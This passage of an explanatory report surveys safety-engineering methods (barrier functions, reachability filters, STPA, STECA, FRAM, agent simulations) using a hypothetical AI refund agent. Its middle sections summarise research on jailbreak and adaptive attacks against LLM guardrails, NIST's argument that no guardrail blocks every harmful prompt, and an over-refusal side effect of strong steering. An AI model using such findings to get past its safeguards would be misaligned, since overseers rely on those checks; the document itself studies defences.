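The cap saves the most money here, and it takes effect before anyone knows about the fault. Without it, the remaining safeguards would allow a loss of $20,000 if the payment service sent duplicates ten times as fast. The retailer can also use the formula to work out how quickly it must act. If it can tolerate a loss of $1,000 at $50 a minute, it has 20 minutes to detect the fault and respond. The current alarm takes longer than that, so even an instant stop would be too late.

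Delay can also make a correction harmful. Suppose the retailer clears the whole surplus in its queue each day instead of half of it. With up-to-date figures, a queue of 1,100 is back at 1,000 the next morning. If the dashboard is a day behind, the retailer will respond to a surplus it has already cleared. The queue then goes 1,100, 1,100, 1,000, 900, 900, 1,000, 1,100 and repeats. The queue settles only if the retailer clears less than 100% of the surplus each day with a one-day delay, or less than about 62% with a two-day delay.

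A controller with old information has to react more gently. A retailer that adjusts its refund agent after each monthly audit, for example, could overcorrect if it tightens the agent's criteria a second time before the first change has shown up in the figures.

### Safe sets and barrier functions

A *safe set* is the set of states that the engineer considers acceptable. A *barrier function*, h(x), turns it into a number that is at least 0 while the system is safe and negative when it isn't. For a retailer with a fixed refund budget, h can simply be the money left. Each step must then satisfy the rule

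h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now)

where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the system may approach the limit. With $10,000 left and γ = 0.2 an hour, the rule gives these limits if the retailer spends as much as it can:

| Hour | Left at the start | Most that may go out | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| 2 | $8,000 | $1,600 | $6,400 |
| 3 | $6,400 | $1,280 | $5,120 |

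After ten hours, at least $1,074 would remain. The budget can't fall below zero, because each hour leaves at least 80% of an amount that wasn't negative. If the retailer spends only $500 in the first hour, it may spend up to $1,900 in the second. With γ = 1, it could spend everything in the first hour, and with γ = 0.05, at most $500. The theorem holds for any of these values, so the choice depends on how cautious the retailer wants to be.

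A *safety filter* is a program that enforces such a rule while interfering as little as possible. If the agent's refunds come to $1,700 in the first hour, the filter does nothing, but if they come to $2,300, it holds back $300. The filter guarantees only that refunds stay within the budget. It would pay the first $2,000 even if all of it went on duplicate refunds, and some of the $300 it holds back may be owed to honest customers.

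### What the guarantee needs

The retailer has to be able to measure the state. If its ledger records a payment only when the confirmation arrives, each lost confirmation makes the remaining budget look larger than it is. The retailer also needs a correct model of the process. The calculation is valid only if refunds held by the filter stay on hold, which isn't guaranteed if the agent can call the payment service directly. And somebody has to define the safe set precisely enough to calculate h. This is easy for a budget, but there is no obvious formula for treating customers fairly.

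Many safety texts include a feedback diagram without the mathematics, with one arrow from "human oversight" to "AI system" and another back. The diagram can help a team notice that a reviewer gets no feedback, but without rates, delays or limits it can't show that the reviewer will act in time. A reader can test a claim of "control-theoretic" safety by asking what the state is, how the process changes, and how large a disturbance the proof allows. If there are no answers, the claim is an analogy and needs other evidence.

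### The "data control" proposal

Existing safety methods for AI tend to work only for particular models or applications. In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) want to develop a general way to analyse AI systems, which they call *data control*, like the one control engineers have for machines. The main obstacle is that control theory normally starts from explicit equations, whereas a trained model's behaviour is implicit in its data and parameters.

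Some basic terms don't carry over either. Control engineers use "stability" for how a process behaves over time, while some machine learning researchers use it for performance that holds up when the data change. The retailer could easily have a refund agent that still makes errors on only 1% of claims when the Christmas receipts arrive, but a queue that doesn't return to 1,000 claims, or the reverse. Ullrich and colleagues therefore propose general definitions of stability, robustness and sensitivity, and distinguish between static, changing and dynamic systems. Researchers would then work out the details for each type of AI.

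This would help people from different fields avoid misunderstanding each other. But a stability theorem applies only to the definition of stability it uses. If researchers redefine stability for AI, they need new proofs, so data control is so far more of a research programme than a source of guarantees.

### Predicting when it is too late to act

Suppose refunds are going out at $50 a minute and the retailer needs ten minutes to stop them. With $400 left, it is still within its budget but will overspend by at least $100 whatever it does. *Reachability analysis* identifies such states in advance by working backwards from failure to every state from which the controller can no longer avoid it. According to *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), the traditional form of this method in robotics requires a known state, a model of how the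 robot's actions change that state, and an expert to specify which states count as failures.

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI agents. It defines failure by what happens in the world, not by what the agent writes. For a shopping assistant, failure could mean that the user's bank balance falls below a month's living costs. The paper defines the value of a situation as the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it does its best from now on. In the refund example, the value is $800 − $500 = $300 with $800 left, and −$100 with $400 left, when the agent can no longer avoid failure.

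Their safety filter has a monitor that estimates this value for each action the agent proposes. If the estimate isn't positive, the filter substitutes an action from a fallback policy trained to keep the system safe. Most guardrails for AI agents only block the action, and Pandya and colleagues point out that this can be dangerous. For example, if a car is heading for an obstacle at high speed, an agent that refuses to steer will cause a crash.

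They report that, in simulations of driving, online shopping and driver assistance, the filter recognised dangerous situations more accurately than guardrails trained on text labels or similar stand-ins for harm, and the agents performed their tasks as well as before. The same filter worked with several different agents. The evidence for the trained filter is experimental, because the mathematics describes an ideal filter that the trained one only approximates. A retailer that knows its balance, its maximum payment rate and its stopping time could calculate the value directly, without a trained monitor.

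*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) uses reachability to predict whether a language model's reply will turn offensive. Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and represent each one as a long list of numbers. Karnik and Bansal treat the list for the latest token as the state, and train a network to predict from it whether the rest of the reply will be offensive. If so, their program can stop the reply or adjust the numbers slightly to steer it away from offensive content. Across five open models, they report earlier and more accurate warnings than previous control-based methods, and far fewer unsafe replies.

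Three simplifications make the problem manageable but weaken any guarantee. First, a list of fixed length represents the language model's state. The full state includes everything the model has stored about the conversation and grows with every token, so the list may leave out something that affects what comes next. Second, the model is assumed to always pick the most likely token, while many applications pick tokens partly at random. Third, text counts as unsafe only if a classifier trained on tweets rates it as offensive, so a polite message promising a refund the customer isn't owed would pass.

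### Barrier functions inside language models

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, apply barrier functions to the same kind of internal numbers. They can't write the barrier function down, since nobody has a formula for harmful text, so they train a network to produce it:

1. They collect safe and unsafe replies from a model and record its internal numbers at each token.
2. They train the network to give values of at least 0 for the safe replies and negative values for the unsafe ones.
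3. While the model writes a new reply, a program checks this value at every token.
4. If the numbers break the barrier rule, the program makes the smallest change that satisfies it.

They tested four open models with up to 9 billion parameters. The table compares each model before and after they added the barrier. The known attacks are nine methods that they also used to produce the training data, though with different harmful requests. The adaptive attack was new and searches for weaknesses in the defended model.

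| Model | Known attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | School maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0% | 70% → 53% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 19.6% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 1.6% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 24.8% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

The barrier stops almost all the known attacks, but its results against the adaptive attack vary much more. Gemma's 53% is an average over five training runs that differed widely. Tran and colleagues conclude that the models remain about as useful as before. That seems right for three of them, but Qwen solves only about half as many maths problems. Stronger steering cuts the adaptive attack's success on Qwen to 2.7%, but it also makes the model refuse 77% of harmless requests in a test of excessive caution, up from 29%, and lowers its general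 knowledge score from 56% to 38%.

The method comes with a theorem that each correction satisfies the learned barrier function's rule, under some assumptions about how the internal numbers change from one token to the next. As Tran and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem doesn't show that the network has learned to tell harmful text from harmless text. An attack can therefore still produce harmful text when the guarantee holds.

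Control theory was still useful here because it provides a quick way to calculate the correction and combine several barriers. The correction takes 2.4 milliseconds per token, compared with at least 140 for the closest earlier method. In a separate test on Qwen, a single barrier trained on one type of harm reduced harmful replies from 22.8% to 4.7% on average, and 14 barriers together reduced them to 0.9%.

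*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh et al., 2026) addresses a weakness of ordinary barrier functions, which allow a system to get arbitrarily close to the limit, where a small error can push it over. The paper adds a reserve that the system may not touch. To keep $1,000 of its budget in reserve, the retailer could calculate a penalty of ln(h / (h − 1,000)), where h is the remaining budget. The penalty is 0.11 with $10,000 left, 0.69 with $2,000 and 4.6 with $1,010, and it grows without bound as the budget approaches $1,000. A controller that keeps the penalty below some fixed value therefore never touches the reserve. The reserve also absorbs measurement errors. If the ledger could be wrong by up to $300, the retailer would still have at least $700.

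Singh and colleagues prove that a similar reserve holds for an idealised language model whose layers form one continuous flow. The proof assumes that a program can adjust the first token's representation at every instant and by any amount, and that the text starts far enough from the toxicity limit and isn't moving towards it too fast. In 150 simulated trials with a tiny model that handled two tokens, no trial crossed the limit, but 1.3% used up part of the reserve. Singh and colleagues think this may be because the simulation made its adjustments in small steps rather than continuously, but they haven't confirmed it. They state that their guarantee doesn't cover deployed language models.

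### NIST's proof about guardrails

On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, and presented it as a reason to monitor and update AI systems continuously. The proof concerns *guardrails*, the rules and filters that block forbidden prompts. It comes from mathematical logic, but the accompanying advice amounts to feedback.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, models guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the program can verify. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because an attacker can always make one longer by adding a harmless sentence. At first, Vassilev also assumes unlimited computing power and prompts of any length. The theorem is that for every such checker there is a true statement about a forbidden prompt that the checker can't verify.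 It adapts Kurt Gödel's famous result that no fixed set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth:

1. Choose a large number n, and consider the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits".
2. The statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because there are only finitely many programs of n bits or less.
3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of these prompts. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found a verified case, and output that prompt.
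4. If n is large enough, this search program is itself shorter than n bits, which contradicts the statement it has just verified.

The statement that the checker can't verify is about how long a program must be to produce the prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether a filter would stop it. Vassilev infers that some harmful prompts will get past any set of guardrails, and NIST's announcement presents this as what the proof shows, but the theorem alone doesn't support that inference. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt would let no attack through. Such a filter would be useless, but to rule it out, the proof would need to specify which legitimate prompts a filter must accept. A second version of the theorem covers prompts of limited length, where a complete list of forbidden prompts exists in principle but would be far too long to compile.

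The practical conclusion has better support from experiments. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which attackers could get nearly every AI agent to break its rules within 10 to 100 attempts, even though only about 3% of attacks succeeded. Adaptive attacks also sometimes succeeded against BarrierSteer on all four models. Vassilev recommends continuous monitoring, but this is not part of the theorem. According to NIST, organisations should keep searching for new attacks with their own red teams, update the guardrails for each one they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make a successful attack require more resources than attackers have.

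Searching and updating form a feedback loop, so delay matters here too. If customers found a prompt that made the agent pay out $300 an hour in false refunds, and the retailer took two days to notice and block it, the retailer would lose $14,400 unless a cap on payments stopped the losses sooner.

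## Describing a system by its interactions: STPA, STECA and FRAM

Control theory needs equations, and no one has them for how a tired reviewer behaves or how a vague refund policy is applied. A team can still write down who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. Safety engineers have built several methods on such descriptions. These methods work for both people and software, even before the team has any data, but they produce lists of ways things could go wrong, not proofs or probabilities.

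### Accidents without a broken part

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the accident model behind the best known of these methods. Her System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) treats safety as a property of the whole system that arises from how its parts interact. In this view, a system is safe as long as it stays within its *safety constraints*, such as a rule that aircraft must keep at least five nautical miles apart. *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) explains that accidents happen when a system violates a constraint because it doesn't adequately handle broken parts, outside disturbances or unsafe interactions.

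A rental car company in Washington state, for example, fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars parked on the local ferries move with their engines off, so they disabled themselves during the crossing, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Leveson and Thomas group this case with the Mars Polar Lander because no component failed in either case.

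Older methods usually divide a system into parts, study each one and combine the results. According to Leveson and Thomas, this works if the parts behave the same alone as they do together, if there are no feedback loops, and if engineers can examine the interactions two at a time. They say most electromechanical systems met these conditions closely enough, but systems that rely heavily on software don't. The refund line doesn't meet them either, because the reviewer's miss rate probably depends on how many proposals the agent sends.

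STAMP is hard to disprove as a theory because it defines control so broadly that almost any accident can be described as "inadequate control". It is more useful as advice about where to look for hazards, judged by whether people who follow it find more of them.

### The control structure and the internal picture

The advice starts with a diagram called a *control structure*, which shows each controller, the process it controls, the commands sent down and the feedback sent back up. A controller can be an algorithm, a person or an organisation, as Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) explain in *From Silos to Systems*, which adapts Leveson's approach to AI. The same entity can be both a controller and a controlled process. The refund agent, for instance, gives commands to the payment service and takes them from the retailer's managers.

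| Controller | Command | Controlled process | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations manager | Set refund policy and daily targets | Agent and reviewer | Refund total, length of the queue |
| Reviewer | Approve or reject | The agent's proposals | None about past mistakes |
| Screening model | Pass or block | The agent's proposals | None |
| Agent | Issue refund | Payment service | Payment confirmation |

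The agent can't reach the payment service directly. Its command takes effect only after the screening model and the reviewer have let it through.

Two cells in the last column are marked "none", so a problem is visible before the analysis begins. But a filled cell doesn't guarantee that the channel works. Leveson and Thomas stress that an arrow in a control structure only means that a channel exists. For example, the payment service may confirm late or not at all, and a reviewer may ignore the refund policy.

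Every controller also has a *process model*, an internal picture of the process it controls. In a person this is a mental model, and in a simple program it may be a few variables. A wrong process model can cause an accident. In 2012 a Tupolev airliner touched down in Moscow so softly, and in such a crosswind, that the switches that detect weight on the wheels didn't activate. Without that signal, the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, would not deploy. The pilots assumed the reversers had deployed and applied high engine power to stop faster. The added power instead drove the aircraft forward until it hit a highway embankment.

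The refund agent's internal picture includes a record for each claim, marked "unpaid", "awaiting confirmation" or "paid". The agent acts on that record, which may not match what has happened in the customer's bank account.

### STPA: from losses to unsafe commands

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) turns these ideas into a procedure. Its four steps are to define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out the loss scenarios that could lead to them.

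For the refund line, the first step could produce this list:

- **Loss L-1:** the retailer pays money it doesn't owe.
- **Loss L-2:** a customer doesn't receive money that the retailer owes.
- **Hazard H-1:** a refund that nobody owes stands approved for payment (leads to L-1).
- **Hazard H-2:** a refund that the retailer owes is still unpaid after its due date (leads to L-2).

Leveson and Thomas advise listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. The analyst inverts each hazard to get a constraint, for example "no refund may stand approved unless the retailer owes it". A further constraint specifies what must happen if prevention fails, such as "if such a refund stands approved, the retailer must detect it and stop the payment".

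The control structure above completes the second step. In the third step, the team asks how each command could lead to a hazard. STPA distinguishes four ways, and the table applies them to "issue refund".

| How the command is unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent doesn't issue a refund when the retailer owes one | H-2 |
| Given | The agent issues a refund when the customer has already received it | H-1 |
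| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent issues a refund before the customer has returned the goods | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The agent continues monthly refund payments after the customer has received the full amount | H-1 |

The last row applies only to commands that last for some time. An ordinary refund is a single payment, so a team would normally write "not applicable" there, but this example assumes that the retailer refunds some purchases in instalments. A command that is unsafe because of its content, such as refunding $80 for a $50 lamp or paying the wrong account, would belong in the "given" row.

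Each entry gives the controller, the command, how the command is unsafe, the circumstances and the hazard. The circumstances must describe the real situation, not the controller's model of it. An entry about a refund should therefore read "when the customer has already received it", not "when the agent wrongly records the payment as failed". The wrong record is only one possible cause, and a team that wrote it into the table could overlook others, such as an employee having already refunded the customer by phone.

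Leveson and Thomas say that the four categories are provably complete, but this claim covers only the ways of giving a command. The team still has to think of the circumstances. If nobody considers a customer who already has the money, the table will lack its most important entry, and checking the categories won't reveal the gap.

STPA also assumes the worst case. The team lists the repeated refund even if the reviewer would usually catch it, because the agent shouldn't issue it and the reviewer might miss it.

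### The customer who is paid twice

In the fourth step, the team looks for *loss scenarios*, which explain how an unsafe command could come about or how a correct command could go wrong on its way. Leveson and Thomas give four reasons why a controller might issue an unsafe command:

- it breaks down
- its decision rule is flawed
- another controller gives it a bad command
- its internal picture is wrong

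If the controller's model of the process is wrong, the team then looks at the feedback. It may be incorrect, late or missing, the controller may misinterpret it, or the designers may never have provided it.

Suppose the agent waits ten minutes for a confirmation and then treats the payment as failed. The payment service normally confirms within a few minutes but may take up to 30 when it is busy. One busy afternoon, a customer is owed $50:

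| Time | What happens | The agent's record |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The payment service receives the approved refund | Awaiting confirmation |
| 14:02 | The service pays the customer $50, but the confirmation has to queue | Awaiting confirmation |
| 14:10 | The ten minutes run out, and the agent proposes the refund again | Unpaid |
| 14:14 | Both checks have approved the repeat, and the service pays another $50 | Awaiting confirmation |
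| 14:20 | The first confirmation arrives | Paid |

Every component met its specification. The agent tried again after ten minutes, as its designers intended. The payment service paid every approved refund and confirmed within 30 minutes. The screening model and the reviewer had to decide whether the claim was genuine, and it was. The mistake was to combine a ten-minute wait with a 30-minute limit, which let the agent try again before the first payment was confirmed. The agent's record shows "paid", just as it would after a single payment, so nobody who reads it would notice the loss.

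Leveson and Thomas warn about controllers that assume a default value when feedback doesn't arrive. Here the default is "unpaid". Changing it to "paid" would only replace one hazard with the other, because a customer whose payment had failed would never get the money. The agent's record needs a fourth possible value, "unknown".

The team can now write requirements. Reversing the unsafe control action gives the general rule that the agent must not issue a refund when the customer has already received it. The scenario makes this more specific:

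1. If no confirmation arrives in time, the agent must record the payment as unknown and ask the payment service what happened before it tries again.
2. The payment service must pay each refund at most once, however many times the command arrives.

Both are useful, but the second is more important. If the first command is still waiting in a queue when the agent asks, the service may reply that it has no record of a payment. The agent would then send the command again, and the service would later carry out both. To prevent this, the retailer can give each refund its own number, which the agent reuses whenever it repeats the command. The service then recognises the repeat and does not pay twice. Using the claim number instead could cause trouble, because a customer might return two items at different times under the same claim and be owed a refund for each.

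Making the agent wait 31 minutes would handle late confirmations but not lost ones. The once-only rule handles both, as well as a network fault that delivers a single command twice.

Other methods could also find this hazard. An FMEA team could find the lost confirmation, and the HAZOP guide word "late" leads a team to the delayed one. STPA adds a direct link from the hazard to the agent's decision rule and to the requirements that would correct that rule.

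Writing scenarios is the least mechanical part of the method. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing isolated causes such as "confirmation delayed", because such a list hides how several conditions combine, as the two time limits do here. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal process for beginners who get stuck. It gives scenarios a fixed structure, similar to that of unsafe control actions, so that reviewers can look for gaps.

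### STECA: checking the plan before anyone builds it

STPA works best when a team has at least a rough design. At the start of a project, the team may have only a *concept of operations*, a document that describes in ordinary language what the system is for, who will use it and how. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) examines this document. Fleming's MIT doctoral thesis, *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* (2015), describes the method in full.

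The main argument for starting the analysis early is that changing a sentence in a concept document is clearly cheaper than changing a finished payment system. Fleming and Leveson cite an estimate that teams make 70–80% of the decisions affecting safety during early concept development. The estimate comes from defence work in 1984, so the exact figure may not apply to AI systems.

As in STPA, the analyst first defines the hazards and constraints. The analyst then goes through the text and asks of each passage who or what is acting, and whether that actor is a controller, a controlled process, a sensor that supplies feedback, or an *actuator* that carries out commands. The answers go into a control structure. Suppose the retailer's original plan for its refund line had read:

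> The agent will propose refunds within an hour of each claim. A second model and a reviewer will check every proposal. The payment service will pay approved refunds and confirm payment. Customer service staff may also give refunds by phone. If wrong refunds increase, the agent's criteria will be tightened.

The last sentence sounds like feedback control, but it doesn't say who will tighten the criteria. The analyst can't fill in the controller's box and has found the first gap. STECA then applies three checks to the whole structure:

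| Check | What the analyst asks | What the plan lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Is somebody responsible for each constraint, and do other goals conflict with it? | A person to adjust the criteria, and a rule for when the one-hour target conflicts with careful checking |
| Complete loops | Does each controller have a goal, a way to act and the feedback it needs? | A measurement of wrong refunds, a time limit for confirmations, and a rule for what the agent does without one |
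| Coordination | Could several controllers give conflicting commands or have different pictures of the same process? | A way for the agent to know that an employee has already paid a refund by phone |

The check for complete loops lets analysts raise the question behind the double payment before anybody writes code. The coordination check reveals another way the same loss can happen. It also affects the solution, because the payment service can recognise a phone refund as a repeat only if the employee and the agent use the same refund number.

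Fleming and Leveson apply STECA to a plan for air traffic control in which aircraft follow paths that computers calculate in advance. Air traffic controllers would have to keep aircraft apart and keep each one on its agreed path. These goals conflict if the agreed path leads towards another aircraft. Fleming and Leveson therefore add a requirement that separation takes priority, and that the separation warning appears more prominently than the path warning if both occur at once. A conventional early analysis of the same plan had listed "human error" as the cause of a hazard involving air traffic controllers, which gives a designer little guidance.

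A document can omit work that people do in practice. The retailer may have a manager who adjusts the agent's criteria every Friday but isn't mentioned in the plan. A complete and consistent plan can also assign work to people who have no time to do it.

### FRAM: how ordinary variation adds up

Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) examines how people do their work in practice, including the undocumented parts. It assumes that things go well and badly for much the same reasons (Hollnagel, 2018). Time, information and staff are always limited, so people constantly adjust what they do. These adjustments are approximate and usually work, but occasionally several coincide and produce a result out of proportion to any of them. Hollnagel calls this *functional resonance*, by analogy with a structure that swings widely when small pushes arrive at the right frequency.

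A FRAM analysis has four steps:

1. Describe the activities, or *functions*, that the work consists of.
2. Work out how much each one varies.
3. Trace how the variations could affect each other.
4. Recommend ways to monitor the variation and to reduce or encourage it.

Hollnagel's practice example is making cup noodles. The instructions on the lid tell the reader to pour in boiling water, but leave out boiling it, which everybody takes for granted. A FRAM analyst tries to find such missing functions. Each function can have up to six aspects, which Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) define in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, a study that applies STECA, STPA and FRAM to AI coding agents. For the function "to review a proposal", the retailer could write:

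| Aspect | Meaning | In the refund line |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function or what it transforms | A proposal that has passed screening |
| Output | The result | Approval or rejection |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The claim file is available |
| Resource | What it uses while it runs | The reviewer's time and attention |
| Control | What regulates it | The written review policy |
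| Time | Time limits | The target for clearing the queue |

The functions connect when the output of one becomes an aspect of another. For example, the proposals an agent outputs become the reviewer's input once they pass screening, and the more proposals there are, the less time the reviewer has for each.

Suppose the analyst watches the reviewer for a week and learns that she normally spends a minute on each proposal, including 15 seconds looking up the customer's recent payments. The policy doesn't require the lookup, but she started doing it on her own, and it catches repeated refunds. On a normal afternoon, 60 proposals arrive each hour, which gives her exactly enough time.

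On a busy afternoon the reviewer has 72 claims an hour to check, or 50 seconds for each. The payment service is busy too, and some confirmations take 12 minutes instead of five. The agent proposes those refunds again after ten minutes, which adds eight proposals an hour. With 80 proposals an hour, she has 45 seconds for each and stops looking up past payments. She then approves the repeats because the claims themselves are genuine.

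Claims rose by a fifth, a computer slowed down a little, and a conscientious employee saved 15 seconds, none of which is unusual. But the conditions that produce repeated refunds also remove the informal check that catches them. A control structure based only on the written policy would not have included that check. The retailer could have a program look up past payments automatically, or have the payment service send a quick "payment in progress" message.

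This kind of analysis takes time because it depends on observing people at work. An analyst who relies on manuals instead will describe the work as managers imagine it. Hollnagel also says that FRAM doesn't presuppose any model of how a system is organised. This seems too strong, since the analyst already uses the six aspects to decide what to look for. Carlucci and colleagues point out two assumptions in FRAM that matter for AI. It normally treats technology as fairly constant, which is often wrong for AI agents, and it attributes variation to people and systems doing their best, not to an agent deliberately evading its checks.

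### What the descriptions leave out

STPA takes the feedback loop from control theory, along with the idea that a controller acts on a model of its process that can be wrong or out of date. It does not use control theory's equations. Leveson and Thomas state that a control structure is not an executable model. Their aircraft example requires automatic braking to begin within "TBD [to be determined] seconds" of touchdown. STPA shows that a limit is necessary, but engineers need calculations or tests to decide what it should be. The same is true of how long the refund agent should wait.

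The method also leaves out probability. Suppose the retailer pays 500 refunds a day, and both checks always approve a repeat payment when a confirmation arrives too late. If one confirmation in 100 is late, the retailer pays five duplicate refunds a day. If one in 100,000 is late, it pays one about every 200 days. The STPA entry would be the same in both cases. Leveson and Thomas defend this choice by arguing that people are bad at estimating the likelihood of unusual events, and they report seeing teams on real projects dismiss plausible hazards as marginal. This is a good reason not to delete a hazard early on, but it doesn't help a retailer with 40 unsafe control actions and one programmer decide where to begin.

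The size of the loss gets only slightly more attention. Stakeholders can rank the losses, and every unsafe control action links back to at least one of them. But a $5 double payment and a $5,000 one count as the same loss, L-1, unless the team distinguishes them from the start.

A control structure also leaves out the inside of an AI model, showing the agent only as a box with a decision rule and an internal picture. With an ordinary program, an analyst can read the code and see that it retries after ten minutes. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of parameters, so an analyst can list "treats silence as failure" as a possibility but can't tell from the diagram how often it would happen. The diagram also shows only commands and information, so it wouldn't reveal a common-cause failure, such as two models misreading the same receipts.

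Finally, Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to produce different control structures and hazards from the same sources. They consider this normal for qualitative methods, which are meant to open such judgements to inspection rather than eliminate them. A retailer could have two people draw the refund line separately and compare the results. This would take a few hours and might be more useful than refining one diagram.

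### Networks and simulations of many agents

A team can discuss every interaction among four controllers, but 50 AI agents that can all communicate with each other form 1,225 pairs. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) develop prompts for finding AI-related causes with STPA, but say that their work doesn't yet fully cover systems with several AI agents. Two other kinds of interaction model are better suited to large numbers of agents.

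A *network model* represents each entity as a point and each channel between two entities as a link. In its simplest form, it can be used to check access. For example, the retailer could check whether every route from an agent to the customer's money passes through the reviewer. If the agents can also issue store credit through a customer service program, that route bypasses the reviewer.

With a few numbers, the same model can show how a mistake spreads. Suppose a large retailer's agents share notes about handling claims, and one of them writes "if no confirmation arrives, pay again". Eight other agents read each agent's notes, and each reader has a 10% chance of adopting the mistake and passing it on. An agent that makes the mistake therefore passes it to an average of 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 others. If few of the readers overlap, the expected number of agents affected, including the first, is:

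1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

If 12 agents read each agent's notes, the average rises to 1.2. The mistake may still die out by chance, but it can now spread through much of the network, even though no agent has become less reliable. Testing agents one at a time would miss this because only the number of links has changed.

In an *agent-based model*, a computer simulates each entity separately, with its own rules, and records what happens when they all act at once. The "agents" can be people, companies or programs as well as AI systems. It is useful when a group's behaviour is hard to predict from that of one member.

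Repeated refunds provide an example. Suppose a large retailer's agents send 80 new payment requests every ten minutes, and the payment service can handle 100. A short outage leaves some requests waiting. At the end of every ten-minute period, the agents repeat each request that is still waiting, so the backlog follows the rule

next backlog = 2 × (current backlog + 80 − 100)

or zero if the service has caught up. The outcome depends on where it starts:

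| Backlog after the outage | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes | After 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 50 | 60 | 80 | 120 |

Below 40 the backlog clears by itself, and above 40 it grows until somebody intervenes. Each agent follows a reasonable rule, and one agent repeating its requests would hardly affect the service. The once-only rule from the STPA analysis would prevent the double payments but not the congestion, because the service would still have to receive and reject every repeat. To prevent the congestion as well, the agents would have to wait longer after each failed attempt.

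The formula treats all the agents alike. A simulation could give each one a different waiting time, have claims arrive at random, and run the same afternoon thousands of times to estimate how often the backlog grows out of control. This restores some of the probabilities that STPA leaves out, but the estimate depends on how accurately the simulation's rules describe the agents' behaviour. An agent built on a language model might contact a colleague, try another payment route, or tell the customer that the money is on its way, rather than simply repeat its request. The retailer could put the real model into the simulation to see what it does, but each run would be slower and more expensive, and it would be harder to work out why the backlog grew.

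## Evidence on whether modelling interactions improves risk analysis

An example constructed to explain a method will naturally suit that method, so the refund line can't show whether interaction models help with real systems. An organisation that is deciding whether to spend time on one would want to know five things:

1. Do analysts find hazards that they would miss with a simpler method?
2. Does the analysis change a design or a decision?
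3. Do different analysts get similar results?
4. Are the results worth the time and money?
5. Do the hazards on the list include incidents that later happen?

An interaction model can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a retailer could discover a new hazard, agree that it is real, and still not change the payment service.

Outside AI, researchers have compared STPA directly with older methods, mostly for vehicles and aircraft. In the AI studies, researchers only apply a method to a system and describe the results.

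### Finding hazards that other methods miss

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees in an experiment with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, most of whom had little experience of safety analysis. Three randomly assigned groups of seven used every method once, each time on a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes or a device that warns pilots of other aircraft nearby). For each method, the students had two hours of training and then two hours to work out safety requirements for the system's software. Each group produced a joint list of requirements.

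| Method | Average share of all requirements listed | Average share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

(The paper's text gives 60% and 30% as the average shares of types for FMEA and fault trees, but its table shows that these are medians.)

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner report that the STPA groups did significantly better than the others. But the shares in the first column add up to 100%, which suggests that a requirement on two lists was counted twice. Otherwise the lists never overlapped, which seems unlikely for three analyses of the same train doors. The STPA groups therefore wrote longer lists, but the figures don't show how many of their requirements the other groups had missed.

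The share of types is more informative, and it differs little between STPA and FMEA. This measure may also favour STPA, because some of the categories come from Leveson's own book on the approach. The whole comparison of lists uses nine group reports, three for each method, and weights trivial and vital requirements equally. It is decent evidence that beginners produce more requirements with STPA than with fault trees, and weaker evidence that they produce more than with FMEA.

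Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, examined how much the lists overlap. They studied a car system that warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes automatically if the driver doesn't react. One of the researchers had already analysed the system with STPA. Another, who had not reviewed those results, then analysed it with FMEA using the same documents.

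A diagram in the paper shows 13 hazards that both analysts found, nine that only the STPA analyst found and eight that only the FMEA analyst found. The detailed table behind it gives a slightly different result. Two of the STPA hazards each match two FMEA entries, so the 13 matching FMEA entries correspond to only 11 STPA hazards. The counts should then be:

- both analysts: 11
- only the STPA analyst: 11
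- only the FMEA analyst: 8
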